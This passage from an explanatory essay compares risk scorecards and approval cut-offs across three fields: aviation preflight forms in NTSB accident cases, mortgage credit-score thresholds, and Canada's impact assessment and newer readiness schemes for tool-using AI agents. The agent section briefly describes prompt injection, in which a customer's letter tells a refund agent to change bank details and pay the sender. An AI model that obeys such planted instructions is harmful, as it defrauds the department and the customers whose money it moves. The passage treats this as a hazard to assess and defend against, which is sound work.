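| Mishap rate among flagged flights | 0.79% | 0.10% |
| Mishap rate among other flights | 0.02% | 0.10% |

Form A picks out flights that are about 36 times as dangerous as the rest. Form B is useless because the flights it flags are no more dangerous than the others. An investigator who scored only the ten mishaps would get the same result for both forms.

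The same doubt applies to the two-level difference in the Survival Flight case. The company's director of safety told the NTSB that areas of possible icing are so large that pilots who made go/no-go decisions by them "would never fly". If the complete worksheet rated most winter flights in Ohio amber critical, it would resemble Form B. Two other companies refused the flight, which is some evidence against this, since they presumably flew on many winter days. Scoring a sample of ordinary flights from the same winter would be a better test.

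Nobody can know whether a cancelled flight would have crashed, but a company can compare the scores of the flights it made with what happened on them. It needs the forms to do this, and the eCFR requires air-ambulance companies to keep them for only 90 days. Survival Flight had 15 bases, and the base involved in the accident was on its 26th flight of the month. If the other bases were equally busy, the company would have made about 1,200 flights in 90 days, which is far too few to compare scores with crashes.

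A study of one company would therefore have to use more common events, such as flights that turned back or met unexpected bad weather. Survival Flight had some records of these. In the two months before the accident, the lead pilot at the same base had noted snow in flight at least four times and had abandoned two of those flights. But the director of safety had received only one formal incident report in a year and a half, so a study based on formal reports would have found almost no incidents to compare with the scores.

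## How a cut-off decides who must sign off

The cut-off determines which flights a manager considers. A manager can approve, change or stop a flight with a high total, but the pilot decides alone when the total is low.

### From the form to the approver

Island Express Helicopters, a charter company in Long Beach, California, had a fairly typical procedure, which the NTSB examined after one of its helicopters crashed in January 2020. Before a flight, the pilot ticked the risks that applied, on a computer or a phone, and the software added up the points. The next step depended on the total:

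| Total | Who could let the flight go | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | The pilot | Nothing |
| 45 to 59 | Director of operations, safety manager or chief pilot | The pilot reduced the risk and got one of them to agree |
| 60 or more | The same three | The same, but the flight was off if nobody could reduce the risk |

At 45 points or more, the software also emailed the director of operations and the safety manager. Neither the director nor the chief pilot could approve his own flight.

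The approver could look at the form, the flight plan, the passenger list and the weight calculations, and could question the pilot by phone. The pilot filed all of these documents online. Managers could open the same documents for a flight with 12 points, but they had no particular reason to. The software saved each form and the time the pilot completed it. The company had no record of how it documented changes to the items and points, and one pilot told investigators that new questions had simply appeared one morning.

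At Island Express, scores in either of the two upper bands went to the same three people. Armed forces usually have more levels of approval. Typically, a company commander can accept a low-risk mission, a battalion commander a moderate-risk one and a brigade commander a high-risk one, while anything riskier needs a general. A senior commander can do more to reduce the risk, such as by finding another crew or delaying the mission. Senior people may also know better what the mission is worth, which is the B in the B/L rule.

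A mission goes to the right approver only if the worksheet rates its risk correctly. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Army for not continuously evaluating and updating its risk worksheets, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The report covers the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people. Two months earlier, inspectors had rated the safety management of the helicopter's battalion 94% compliant. Their checklist covered whether a unit had a standard process for approving missions, but a unit could have such a process and still use outdated worksheets. The collision is weak evidence about the approval system itself, because most of the problems the NTSB identified concerned helicopter routes, air traffic control and collision warnings.

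### Why a low total cuts out the approver

Suppose the chief pilot of the invented helicopter company reviews every flight that scores above 15. The form has no item for ridge landings, so a ridge flight that is as dangerous as an airport flight with 17 points scores only 12 and leaves without a review. The chief pilot may know more about ridges than anyone else in the company and might have seen the danger in a minute if asked.

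A total that is too high does less damage than one that is too low, which the company may discover only after an accident. When the total is too high, the chief pilot gets a call about a safe flight, approves it within a few minutes, and learns that the form scores this kind of flight too high. If there are too many such calls, managers may start approving flights without reading the forms, but they can notice themselves doing it.

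### Island Express, 2020

On 26 January 2020, an Island Express pilot was due to fly eight passengers, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant, from Orange County to Camarillo. He filled in the form in two minutes, finishing at 6:57. He ticked an item for cloud below 2,000 feet and others unrelated to the weather, for a total of 12. The helicopter took off at 9:07. About 40 minutes later, the pilot flew into cloud, lost his sense of which way was up and crashed into a hillside, killing everyone on board.

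By take-off, the reported visibility at Van Nuys, on the pilot's planned route, was 2.5 miles, worse than the forecast available when he filled in the form. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021) identifies two more items that an updated form would have included, one for visibility under 3 miles and one for needing a special clearance. This clearance lets a pilot fly by sight through controlled airspace when the weather is below the usual limits.

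| Entry | Points | What the pilot had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Form as completed at 6:57 | 12 | Nothing |
| Visibility under 3 miles | +9 | Call the chief pilot or the director of operations |
| Special clearance on the route | +8 | Write down an alternative plan |
| Having made the call | −8 | |
| Updated total | 21 | |

Without the deduction, the total would still have been 29, far below 45, and the flight would still have been rated low-risk. But the two items would have required a conversation and a plan B regardless of the total. An item that triggers a review by itself is a milder version of a hard stop, and in this case such items were the only part of the form that could have brought in a manager.

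The deduction is odd because a phone call cancels 8 of the 9 points for poor visibility without changing the visibility. A change that the manager and pilot agree on, such as a later departure, could reasonably earn credit, but this form gives credit for the discussion itself.

The pilot might have called the chief pilot or the director of operations, but he was the chief pilot himself, so only the director was left. The director said he expected a new form after any significant change in the weather. The company had never put this in writing, and two other pilots said they knew of no guidance on when to fill in the form.

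The NTSB found no elevated or high scores on the company's forms from November 2019 to January 2020. (Aviation Week's *Island Express S-76 Accident* says there had been none for 14 months, but the records the NTSB describes cover about three.) The company flew about 495 charters in 2019, so at that rate the three months included roughly 120. Pilots may have been calling off the worst flights before scoring them, since the company cancelled 150 flights for weather in 2019 and 13 more in the two days before the accident.

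But the cut-off also seems to have been too high for any flight to reach. Aviation Week reports that when the NTSB discussed the case in public, board member Jennifer Homendy said she had filled in the form for a worst-case scenario and got 37. If the worst case scores 37, a rule that managers must review flights at 45 has no effect. Another member, Michael Graham, said he was "not a big fan" of numbered forms.

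The NTSB considers it unlikely that a call to the director would have stopped the flight. He had checked the weather that morning and expected a delay of an hour at most. He did not tell the pilot this because he trusted the pilot to make his own decisions. Orbic Air's president was in much the same position in 2024. The NTSB suggests that discussing the flight and writing down an alternative might still have made the pilot more willing to divert. Pilots tend to stick to a plan more stubbornly as they near the destination, and this pilot had no other plan. The NTSB's suggestion is plausible, though nobody can test it.

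### Scoring to stay under the line

If the cut-off is 45, a pilot who wants to go can avoid a review by lowering a total from 46 to 44, but gains nothing by lowering it from 30 to 28. Dan Ramirez, who runs the charter company GMJ Air Shuttle, says in NBAA's *FRATs Offer Added Level of Safety* (2022) that there are many examples of crews who "pencil-whipped" the form because they felt pressure to make the flight happen. In other words, they wrote down whatever would produce a "go". At his company, dispatchers score each flight without seeing the crew's answers, and the two sides compare results before departure.

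Ramirez offers no figures. Banks have better evidence because their software can record every attempt to score a loan. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that loans were more likely to default if the loan officer had run the scoring more often, which suggests that officers were adjusting the facts until they got the result they wanted. According to a summary of the published paper, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the practice was widespread, and low-performing officers did it more towards the end of the year. The practice cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity.

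These were facts such as income and expenses, which seem hard to falsify. A preflight form includes more subjective items, such as how tired the pilot is. An operator could look for the same behaviour by saving every version of a form, or by checking whether a suspicious number of totals fall just under the cut-off. At Island Express, the second check would have found nothing, because a pilot with 12 points had no reason to hide any.

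### The credit score of 620

American mortgage lending is the best-measured case of what happens at a cut-off. Lenders use the FICO credit score, on which a higher number means a safer borrower, so people who score 620 should default very slightly less often than those who score 619. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) studied subprime loans, made to riskier borrowers, that lenders had sold to investors. Among borrowers who had supplied little documentation, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below. An early version of the study, quoted in the blog post *Securitization Means Loss Of Information* (2009), associated a doubling in the volume of loans sold with about 20% more defaults.

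Keys and colleagues attribute this to investors, who were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with a score of at least 620. A lender who expects to sell a loan loses less if the borrower stops paying, and so has less reason to check the borrower carefully.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, trace the cut-off to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Fannie Mae had found that borrowers who scored 620 or less were a very small group but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders setting out how closely they should examine each application:

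| Credit score | Review |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic |
| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive |
| Below 620 | Particularly detailed, with a presumption against lending |

So 620 began as a cut-off for closer review, much like the ones that send a flight to the chief pilot. Both companies built it into the software they gave lenders. If the software approved a loan, there was usually no further review. Otherwise, a person might look into the applicant's savings and unusual sources of income, and sometimes hold an interview.

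Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote the rule for loans that lenders meant to sell to them. Lenders then used the same software, along with its cut-off, for loans they kept, for loans too large for either company to buy, and for subprime loans they sold to private investors. This wider use was not entirely unchecked, since Freddie Mac had worked with the rating agency Standard & Poor's to validate its software for loans outside its own limits.

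Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at both 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. If ease of sale explained the jump in defaults at 620, the share sold should have jumped there too. The differences in checking also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors, and that the 620 cut-off governed sales only in the second. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had been owned by both kinds of buyer at different times. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still found that selling loans affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little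 documentation.

Bubb and Kaufman explain the origin of the 620 cut-off better, because they quote the letters that introduced it. It is less clear whether the prospect of selling loans made lenders more careless with poorly documented ones. Both sides agree that borrowers just above the cut-off defaulted more often because lenders examined them less closely, and this matters more to anyone designing a sign-off rule than the points they dispute.

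### Where the line for a review belongs

A jump in defaults does not prove that a cut-off is in the wrong place. Bubb and Kaufman show this with a simple model. Suppose that a review costs c, as a share of the loan, and detects a fraction s of the borrowers who would default. If a borrower's chance of defaulting is p and defaulters repay nothing, the review saves ps on average. It is worth doing if ps is greater than c, or:

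p > c/s

If a review costs 0.1% of the loan and catches one in ten defaulters, it saves money only when the chance of default is above 1%. Borrowers whose risk is just below 1% will default more often than those just above it, because no review has screened out any of the likely defaulters. Reviewing them too would reduce their defaults but cost more than it saved.

The same reasoning applies to flights. In the earlier invented example, a crash costs $50 million and the company should cancel any flight with a risk above 1 in 10,000. Suppose that a review takes $100 of a manager's time and stops one in ten of the flights that would crash. If the manager rarely cancels a safe flight, a review is worth doing whenever the risk is above 1 in 50,000. The cut-off for a review should therefore be far lower than the cut-off for cancelling. A company whose managers are never asked to review a flight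 has probably set the review cut-off too high, unless its managers are so poor at spotting danger that reviews aren't worth their cost.

### Approval by exception

Under approval by exception, operations go ahead unless something unusual sends them to a manager. This lets managers concentrate on the cases that need their attention, but a manager who receives no exceptions can't tell whether the month was safe or the form isn't working. The only way to find out is to review some of the operations that passed. The director at Island Express did occasional spot checks, but only to see whether pilots had filled in the form. In October 2019, three months before the crash, an outside auditor noted that the company did not use its completed forms to look for hazards.

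Another operator required a manager to approve every flight, whatever the form showed. After a pilot took off in weather below the company's limits and crashed, the NTSB could not find a form for the flight or determine who had approved it. Requiring approval for every flight avoids the problem of a badly placed cut-off, but it still depends on people following the procedure and leaving a record.

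A waiver is a different kind of exception, which allows an operation to go ahead even though it fails a requirement. Fannie Mae set no minimum score for the loans it bought, and underwriters could approve someone below 620 if other strengths made up for the score. These exceptions are sensible if the score is only a rough guide, but they only helped good borrowers with low scores, since a bad borrower with a high score usually got an automatic approval. Pilots who score below a cut-off are in the same position as that bad borrower.

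Waivers also need a written reason that somebody can check later. If an underwriter writes "large savings" on the file, the lender can find out whether people approved for that reason repaid their loans. A signature alone doesn't show the lender whether the underwriter used good judgement or acted out of habit.

### What a second reader can add

The best evidence that sign-off can work comes from a large European bank. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed 76,372 mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011. A loan officer entered the facts, and the software produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the size of the loan with the value of the home. Officers could approve green applications on their own. Yellow ones went to a risk manager, who read the documents, questioned the officer by phone or email, and made the final decision. The bank refused red applications, which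 made up less than 1% of the total.

In May 2009, the bank began sending more applications to risk managers. For loans worth 90% to 100% of the home's value, loan officers could still approve applications rated 5 themselves, but those rated 6 now needed a risk manager's approval. After the change, 4.36% of the loans rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6, the riskier rating. Defaults had also dropped at the 620 line, but there was no such drop between ratings 5 and 6 before the change. Berg estimates that involving a risk manager reduced defaults by more than half.

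Some officers had changed their entries to avoid a review. Berg could see their original entries, and accounting for the changes reduced the estimated effect slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed, but a review with a high approval rate can still be useful if the few applicants it rejects are much more likely to default. Suppose that 5% of all these applicants would have defaulted, and that only 2.5% of the accepted ones did. The rejected fifth must then have had a default rate of about 15%, which is also Berg's estimate.

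One rejected application shows what the score could miss. The buyers wanted an old house that clearly needed renovation, but they had not budgeted for the work, could not have afforded it and did not seem able to do it themselves. None of this affected the rating, but anyone who read the file sceptically would have noticed it.

Some of the benefit may come from the prospect of a review. In a 2014 presentation, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against making someone a Catholic saint. These officials rarely blocked a candidate, but their presence made others behave properly. If loan officers similarly prepared better applications because a risk manager would read them, the rejected applications need not have been as bad as 15%.

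This is compatible with Dawes's finding that simple sums predict better than experts do. Dawes gave both the same information, whereas the risk managers saw documents whose contents the rating only partly used. They also did not replace the score, which still determined which files they read. A chief pilot is unlikely to improve on the form by adding it up again, but might by asking how the pilot will get home if the cloud comes down.

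An approver's independence may matter more than their rank. The reviews helped experienced loan officers as much as inexperienced ones, and Berg attributes the benefit to opposing incentives. The bank rewarded officers for the volume they lent, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. This is one bank, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of sign-off on flights comparably, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a more senior approver is always better. In a military chain of approval, every commander may want the mission to succeed. The NTSB notes that soldiers in the battalion involved in the Potomac collision had raised concerns in a survey about keeping old helicopters going for "no-fail" missions. Ramirez's dispatchers, who score the flight separately from the crew, are closer to the bank's arrangement, though they also work for a company that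 earns its money by flying.

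## Scoring AI systems that use tools

Canadian federal departments must score their automated systems on a points form called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the total determines how much outside review each system needs. Unlike a pilot, who scores each flight, a department scores a whole system, so if the score is too low, every letter or payment the system handles goes out with too little review until somebody fills in the form again.

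### How the Canadian form works

The form has 65 questions about risk, in six areas. The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum score for each:

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who built it, who is accountable for it |
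| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | How easy it is to explain, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as benefits or permits |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards, and produce a mitigation score of up to 77. A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), and nothing if it earns fewer. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels: little to no impact (up to 25%), moderate (26% to 50%), high (51% to 75%) or very high (76% or more).

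Anyone who doesn't know the answer to a question has to pick the option with the fewest points. On a risk form this is backwards, because a department that knows little about its system can get a lower score than one that has looked and found problems.

A system's impact level determines what a department must do before using it. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the requirements for Level I, and Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* lists those for Level II. Both assessments used an earlier version of the form.

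| Requirement | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Public notice | None | A plain-language notice wherever people use the service |
| Explanation | A general description | A specific explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service |
| Human involvement in each decision | Not required | Not required |
| Approval to operate | None | None |

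At Levels III and IV, the requirements for peer review and human involvement become stricter.

The form supports a directive on government decisions about clients, such as whether somebody gets a work permit. The directive applies even to systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision (Government of Canada, 2024). Its purpose is to keep automation compatible with principles of administrative law such as transparency and procedural fairness (Government of Canada, *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, 2025). The form's designers evidently pictured a system that takes in a case and produces a decision or a recommendation.

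An agent that decides cases would presumably fall under the directive too, but the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* lists its guidance on working with AI agents separately, under generative AI. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the form calls it a work in progress, so it may change.

### From drafting replies to issuing refunds

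Suppose a department uses a language model to draft replies to people who write in about money they are owed. A clerk reads each draft before sending it. After a year of good results, the department lets the model send the replies itself, correct people's records and issue refunds.

The pay department's assessment is a realistic starting point. It gave 54 risk points to an AI assistant that advises staff on old pay cases and never takes action. This example assumes that the reply-drafting model would get the same answers. The points are from the version of the form that PSPC used. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, so Level II covered roughly 33 to 63 points.

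| Question | Drafting replies | Acting alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of automation | Partial: 2 | Full: 4 | +2 |
| Kind of decision | None ticked: 0 | Economic interests: 1 | +1 |
| Can the effects of the decision be reversed? | Likely: 2 | With difficulty: 3 | +1 |
| Effect on people's economic interests | Little or none: 1 | Moderate: 2 | +1 |
| Does the system use judgement? | Yes: 4 | Yes: 4 | 0 |
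| Does it interface with other IT systems? | Yes: 4 | Yes: 4 | 0 |
| All other questions | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Raw impact score | 54 | 59 | +5 |

The 4 points for full automation are inferred from the older form, whose impact area had a maximum of 42 points. The other questions in that area account for 38 points if their four-step scales run from 1 to 4. The other new values follow the pattern of published answers.

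The pay assistant had 38 of the 46 mitigation points, including 1 for keeping information in a closed system. The refund agent would lose that point and have 37, just above the 36.8 it needs for the deduction. So the final score rises from 46 to 50, or from 37% to 40% of the maximum, and the system stays at Level II.

The older form added 4 points if the stakes of the decisions were very high. Even if a stricter assessor added those points and made no deduction for mitigation, the agent would score 63, exactly 50%, which is still Level II.

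The department has to review and update the assessment form whenever a system's functions or scope change. In this example, it does so honestly and gets the same level as before. On the version that the pay department used, Level II required no approval and allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The department could therefore remove the clerk who used to read every draft, and no one more senior would have to agree.

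The score moves so little because most of the points are for the data a system uses. The pay assistant got 31 of its 54 points for things like using personal information and drawing on several sources, and the drafting model and the refund agent use the same data. Only 2 points depended on how much the assistant could do on its own.

The current form has some better questions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one on whether malicious actors are especially likely to exploit the system, with fraud for financial gain as the example. Anyone scoring a refund agent should answer yes. Another covers the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. But the 2025 wording drops the questions about very high stakes and about whether people can override the system, keeping only the follow-up on whether the department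 logs overrides. Level II on the current form spans about 40 points, so a system in the middle would need more than 20 extra points to reach Level III.

### Hazards with no question of their own

Even with the 2025 wording, four of the main differences between a drafting model and an acting one would earn few points or none.

- **Permissions.** One question covers whether the department can grant and revoke access to the system, which concerns the people who use it. None covers what the system itself may open or change. The answer to "Will the system interface with other IT systems?" is yes for a model that can read one customer's file, and also for one that can edit everybody's.
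- **Irreversible actions.** The question about reversibility concerns the effects of the decision. A department may be able to reclaim a mistaken refund, but it cannot unsend an email that gave one customer's records to another, and sending that email was never a "decision" in the form's sense.
- **Hostile instructions.** A customer's letter can contain a sentence that tells the model to approve a refund, and the model may obey it. This is called prompt injection. The question about exploitation touches on it, but a yes is the same answer whether the system reads only staff notes or letters from anyone in the world.
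- **Chains of steps.** Several questions concern audit trails, which help officials to reconstruct what happened afterwards. None concerns how many actions the system may take, or how much money it may pay out, before a person looks. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong and the errors are independent, a job with 20 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

These hazards can combine. A letter could contain instructions for the agent to update the sender's bank details and then send a refund to the new account. Both actions are a normal part of the job, so the danger comes from who requested them and from the lack of a check between them.

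The department could describe all of this in the form's text boxes, but text answers don't add to the score. Besides completing the form, departments have to consult lawyers, test their systems and monitor the results. Competent security reviewers would probably notice that a stranger's letter could trigger a payment, but the form's score wouldn't be what prompted them to look.

### How departments answer the questions

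People using a scorecard also need to give the same facts the same points, which is the scoring step in Kane's chain. Three published assessments suggest that Canadian departments don't always do this.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers two rule-based tools that sort work-permit applications and can confirm that a routine applicant is eligible. One question is whether the system does something a human would not otherwise do. IRCC answered yes, which scored 2 points, because the tools scan the information faster and summarise it for officers. PSPC answered no for the pay assistant, although it also summarises information for staff.

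The pay department also gave its assistant 2 points instead of 1 for its effect on health and well-being, reasoning that staff would have less tedious work and less stress. This benefit raised the risk score. The department answered both that the assistant would interface with other IT systems and that its information would stay in a closed system with no connections to any other system. Employment and Social Development Canada gave the same two answers. Either the question about closed systems is unclear or both departments answered it carelessly.

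An answer can change a system's level when the total is close to a cut-off. The employment department's model predicts whether recalculating an old unemployment claim would change the benefit, so that the programme can close claims with no predicted change. Staff check a random sample of these claims. The department described the system as partial automation that needs no judgement, and it scored 30, or 24%, which is Level I. If the department had described it as full automation that needs judgement, the score would have been 36, or 29%, which is Level II and requires a review by somebody outside the project.

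The department may have been right, since the model only sorts claims. But the department acknowledges that the worst case is the model classifying a claim as needing no change when the claimant is owed more money. It puts the model's accuracy in identifying no-change claims at 90%.

Three assessments are too few to estimate how often departments disagree. A proper test would have several teams score the same system independently.

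### Scorecards designed for agents

In 2026, several groups proposed schemes that rate agents specifically. Benchmarks of what agents can do often leave out the same hazards that the Canadian form does. Naik and colleagues, who developed AgentStripes, ran a keyword search on the descriptions of 103 agent benchmarks. Only eight seemed to deal with authorisation, 11 with consequential actions and three with the security of an agent's memory.

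AgentStripes rates one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. It covers capabilities such as stopping runs from continuing without limit, controlling consequential actions and protecting secrets such as passwords. Assessors rate each capability and separately record the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points, but it must also pass gates, one of which requires that someone has demonstrated the safety behaviours in actual runs before the agent can get more than two stripes. An agent with 80 points would have six stripes on points alone, but it gets at most two if the only evidence is its code and a manual.

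Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a production-readiness index with four ratings from 0 to 100. Evaluation (E) covers how the agent behaves in tests. Context (Q) covers its instructions, its tool descriptions and its protection against injected instructions. Compliance (C) covers laws and internal rules, and governance (G) covers matters such as who owns the agent and how to roll back what it does. With equal weights, the index is:

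index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

Some findings automatically block deployment. If the agent misused a tool or had a critical safety failure, for example, the index is capped just below the lowest passing score. A refund agent that paid the wrong account in testing would be blocked even if its documentation was good.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a risk framework for agents that help develop drugs. An assessor first places the agent on a ten-level ladder of base risk, then applies multipliers for the context. The main considerations are how much the agent can do alone, whether its actions are reversible, how transparent it is and how it could affect patients.

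VITAL handles permissions best. The assessor has to consider everything the agent could reach through its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed or somebody attacked it. Suppose the reply-drafting model logs in with a clerk's account, which can also issue refunds. On the Canadian form it counts as an adviser, because its job is to write drafts. Under VITAL it has the base risk of a system that can pay out money, even if nobody has authorised it to issue refunds. Human review counts as a control to test and does not lower the base risk, so the base risk would already reflect what the model could do alone if a department later removed the clerk.

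The schemes also handle missing information better than the Canadian form does. If evidence for one of the four ratings is missing, Bousetouane's index blocks the release until somebody supplies it, which is the safer approach for deciding on a release. AgentStripes reports the level as undetermined and gives a range, which is more informative for someone comparing products.

### How the combination rule changes the verdict

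Two schemes can give different scores from the same ratings because they combine the ratings differently. The OpenSSF Scorecard, which rates the security of open-source software, takes a weighted average. The ML Test Score, an older scheme for machine-learning systems, takes the lowest of four section scores. Bousetouane uses a geometric mean, so a low rating reduces the score more than it would with an ordinary average.

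Here are three invented refund agents, with an invented pass mark of 70:

| Agent | E | Q | C | G | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody owns it or can undo its actions | 95 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 74 | 63 | 20 |
| B: monitoring is patchy | 85 | 85 | 85 | 50 | 76 | 74 | 50 |
| C: paid a stranger in testing | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

All three agents pass on the average. A fails on the geometric mean, and both A and B fail on the lowest rating. C passes under all three rules because its ratings are all high, so only a hard stop for misusing a tool would block it.

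Bousetouane acknowledges that the geometric mean limits offsetting without eliminating it. An agent with perfect ratings for everything else would reach 70 with a governance rating of just 24. Under an ordinary average, it would pass with a governance rating of zero. Taking the lowest rating prevents offsetting altogether, but it is a poor rule when ratings are unreliable, because a single harsh or mistaken rating can block a good agent.

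Dawes found that exact weights rarely matter much for ranking. Similarly, when Naik and colleagues applied AgentStripes to 30 public agents, the outcome depended on the thresholds for each level rather than the scoring weights. Designers might do better to debate which hazards should block an agent outright than whether a hazard deserves 3 points or 4.

### How far the ratings repeat

The 30 agents were public Python projects, and the judges were language models that had access only to code and documentation, so no agent could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The judges could not determine a level for the other 12 because they lacked the necessary files.

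When the same judging process ran again on the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels were the same. If two sets of judges had assigned one stripe, two stripes and "undetermined" at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 14 or 15 agents.

When the judges saw a different selection of evidence about the same agents, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. About that many would match by chance if the 22 had a similar mix of results. Some of the changes may be improvements, since a judge who sees the right file can replace "undetermined" with a level. But a company could not rely on a level that depends so heavily on which files the judges are given. It would also have an incentive to choose the files carefully, as loan officers did with the facts they entered.

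Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. All the judges came from one family of models, so they may make the same mistakes. Naik and colleagues cite research in which language models' judgments of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with the results of running it. In other research, models that compared two answers often changed their verdict when the order changed.

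AgentStripes acknowledges that its rules were revised after the first results, so the 30 projects are not an independent test. It also says that the settings are not yet calibrated and the levels not yet validated, and it proposes a study to do this. In Kane's terms, there is some evidence for scoring and generalisation, but almost none that an agent with more stripes causes less harm.

VITAL has less evidence of this kind. Its designers reviewed 113 sources, interviewed 18 experts and applied the framework to four tasks, including choosing hospitals for a trial and rescuing a trial that has recruited too few patients, which shows that people can use it. Burugupalli and colleagues say that future work should test whether different assessors reach the same result. This matters a great deal because VITAL's first step is to place an agent on a ten-level ladder.

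### Tests against failures and tests against harm

Bousetouane comes closest to testing prediction, by checking whether agents with lower scores on the index failed more often in unfamiliar situations. The tests covered 12 combinations of field (healthcare or finance), capability (three levels) and context quality (two levels), and a larger analysis covered 10,000 turns of conversation. Bousetouane reports that the index separated riskier set-ups from safer ones. Good context made agents much more reliable, while a more capable model helped but was not enough to make an agent ready.

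This evidence is useful, particularly the finding about context. A department that changes a model's instructions or tools changes its risk, even if the model stays the same. But the failures were in traps set by ProofAgent Harness, which also produces the evaluation rating, and Bousetouane works for the company behind it. As with the heart-surgery scores, a good result on the designer's own cases may not carry over to other settings.

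The experiment also did not vary governance. Systems that score well on ownership, approval and rollback may well cause less harm, but an experiment that compares models and instructions cannot show this. These precautions matter most after something has gone wrong in use, which a test that sets traps hardly covers.

Another scheme, CLEAR, combines cost, speed, success, assurance and reliability. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who lead deployments at companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. CLEAR therefore matches expert opinion fairly well, but this doesn't show whether the experts were right. Naik and colleagues also cite a warning from an audit against treating an agent's safety score as a stable property. If the score changes with the test, it is even less likely to apply to a deployment such as a customer-service inbox.

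Neither these schemes nor the Canadian form appears to have been tested against harm in real deployments. The Canadian form attaches no rate of harm to any of its four levels, so a department can learn from it that its refund agent has a "moderate" impact, but not how many wrong refunds to expect.

Scores for common kinds of harm would be easier to check against outcomes than scores in aviation, where accidents are rare. A refund agent that handles 2,000 cases a week and gets 1% of them wrong makes more than 1,000 errors a year. The department could compare those errors with the scores it gave to different versions of the agent or kinds of case. It would still learn little about rare disasters, such as an attacker using one letter to empty an account. For those, it would have to rely on hard stops and limits on what the agent can reach.

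## Capability thresholds at frontier AI laboratories

Before OpenAI or Anthropic releases a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), staff test it for a few dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's own rules require safeguards or a halt. The threshold is a cut-off, and crossing it leads to a sign-off, but staff do not add up points as they would with a scorecard.

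### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI (2023) called its rules the Preparedness Framework and included a scorecard. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would do this twice, first for the model without safeguards and then with the safeguards in place. The second rating determined what OpenAI could do with the model:

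| Worst rating with safeguards | Release? | Further development? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | Only to make it safer |

Under these rules, a high rating in one category was enough to block release, whereas most preflight forms allow low scores in other categories to offset a high one.

Each level described what a model could do. In cybersecurity, a model was rated medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at key tasks. It was rated critical if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI called its definitions speculative and expected to refine them.

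### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in the company's decisions. It kept three categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear threats to a list for further research and removed persuasion.

A model now reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the change, ties each threshold to commitments:

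| Threshold | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security controls, for example against theft of the model |
| Critical | The same | Safeguards as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet |

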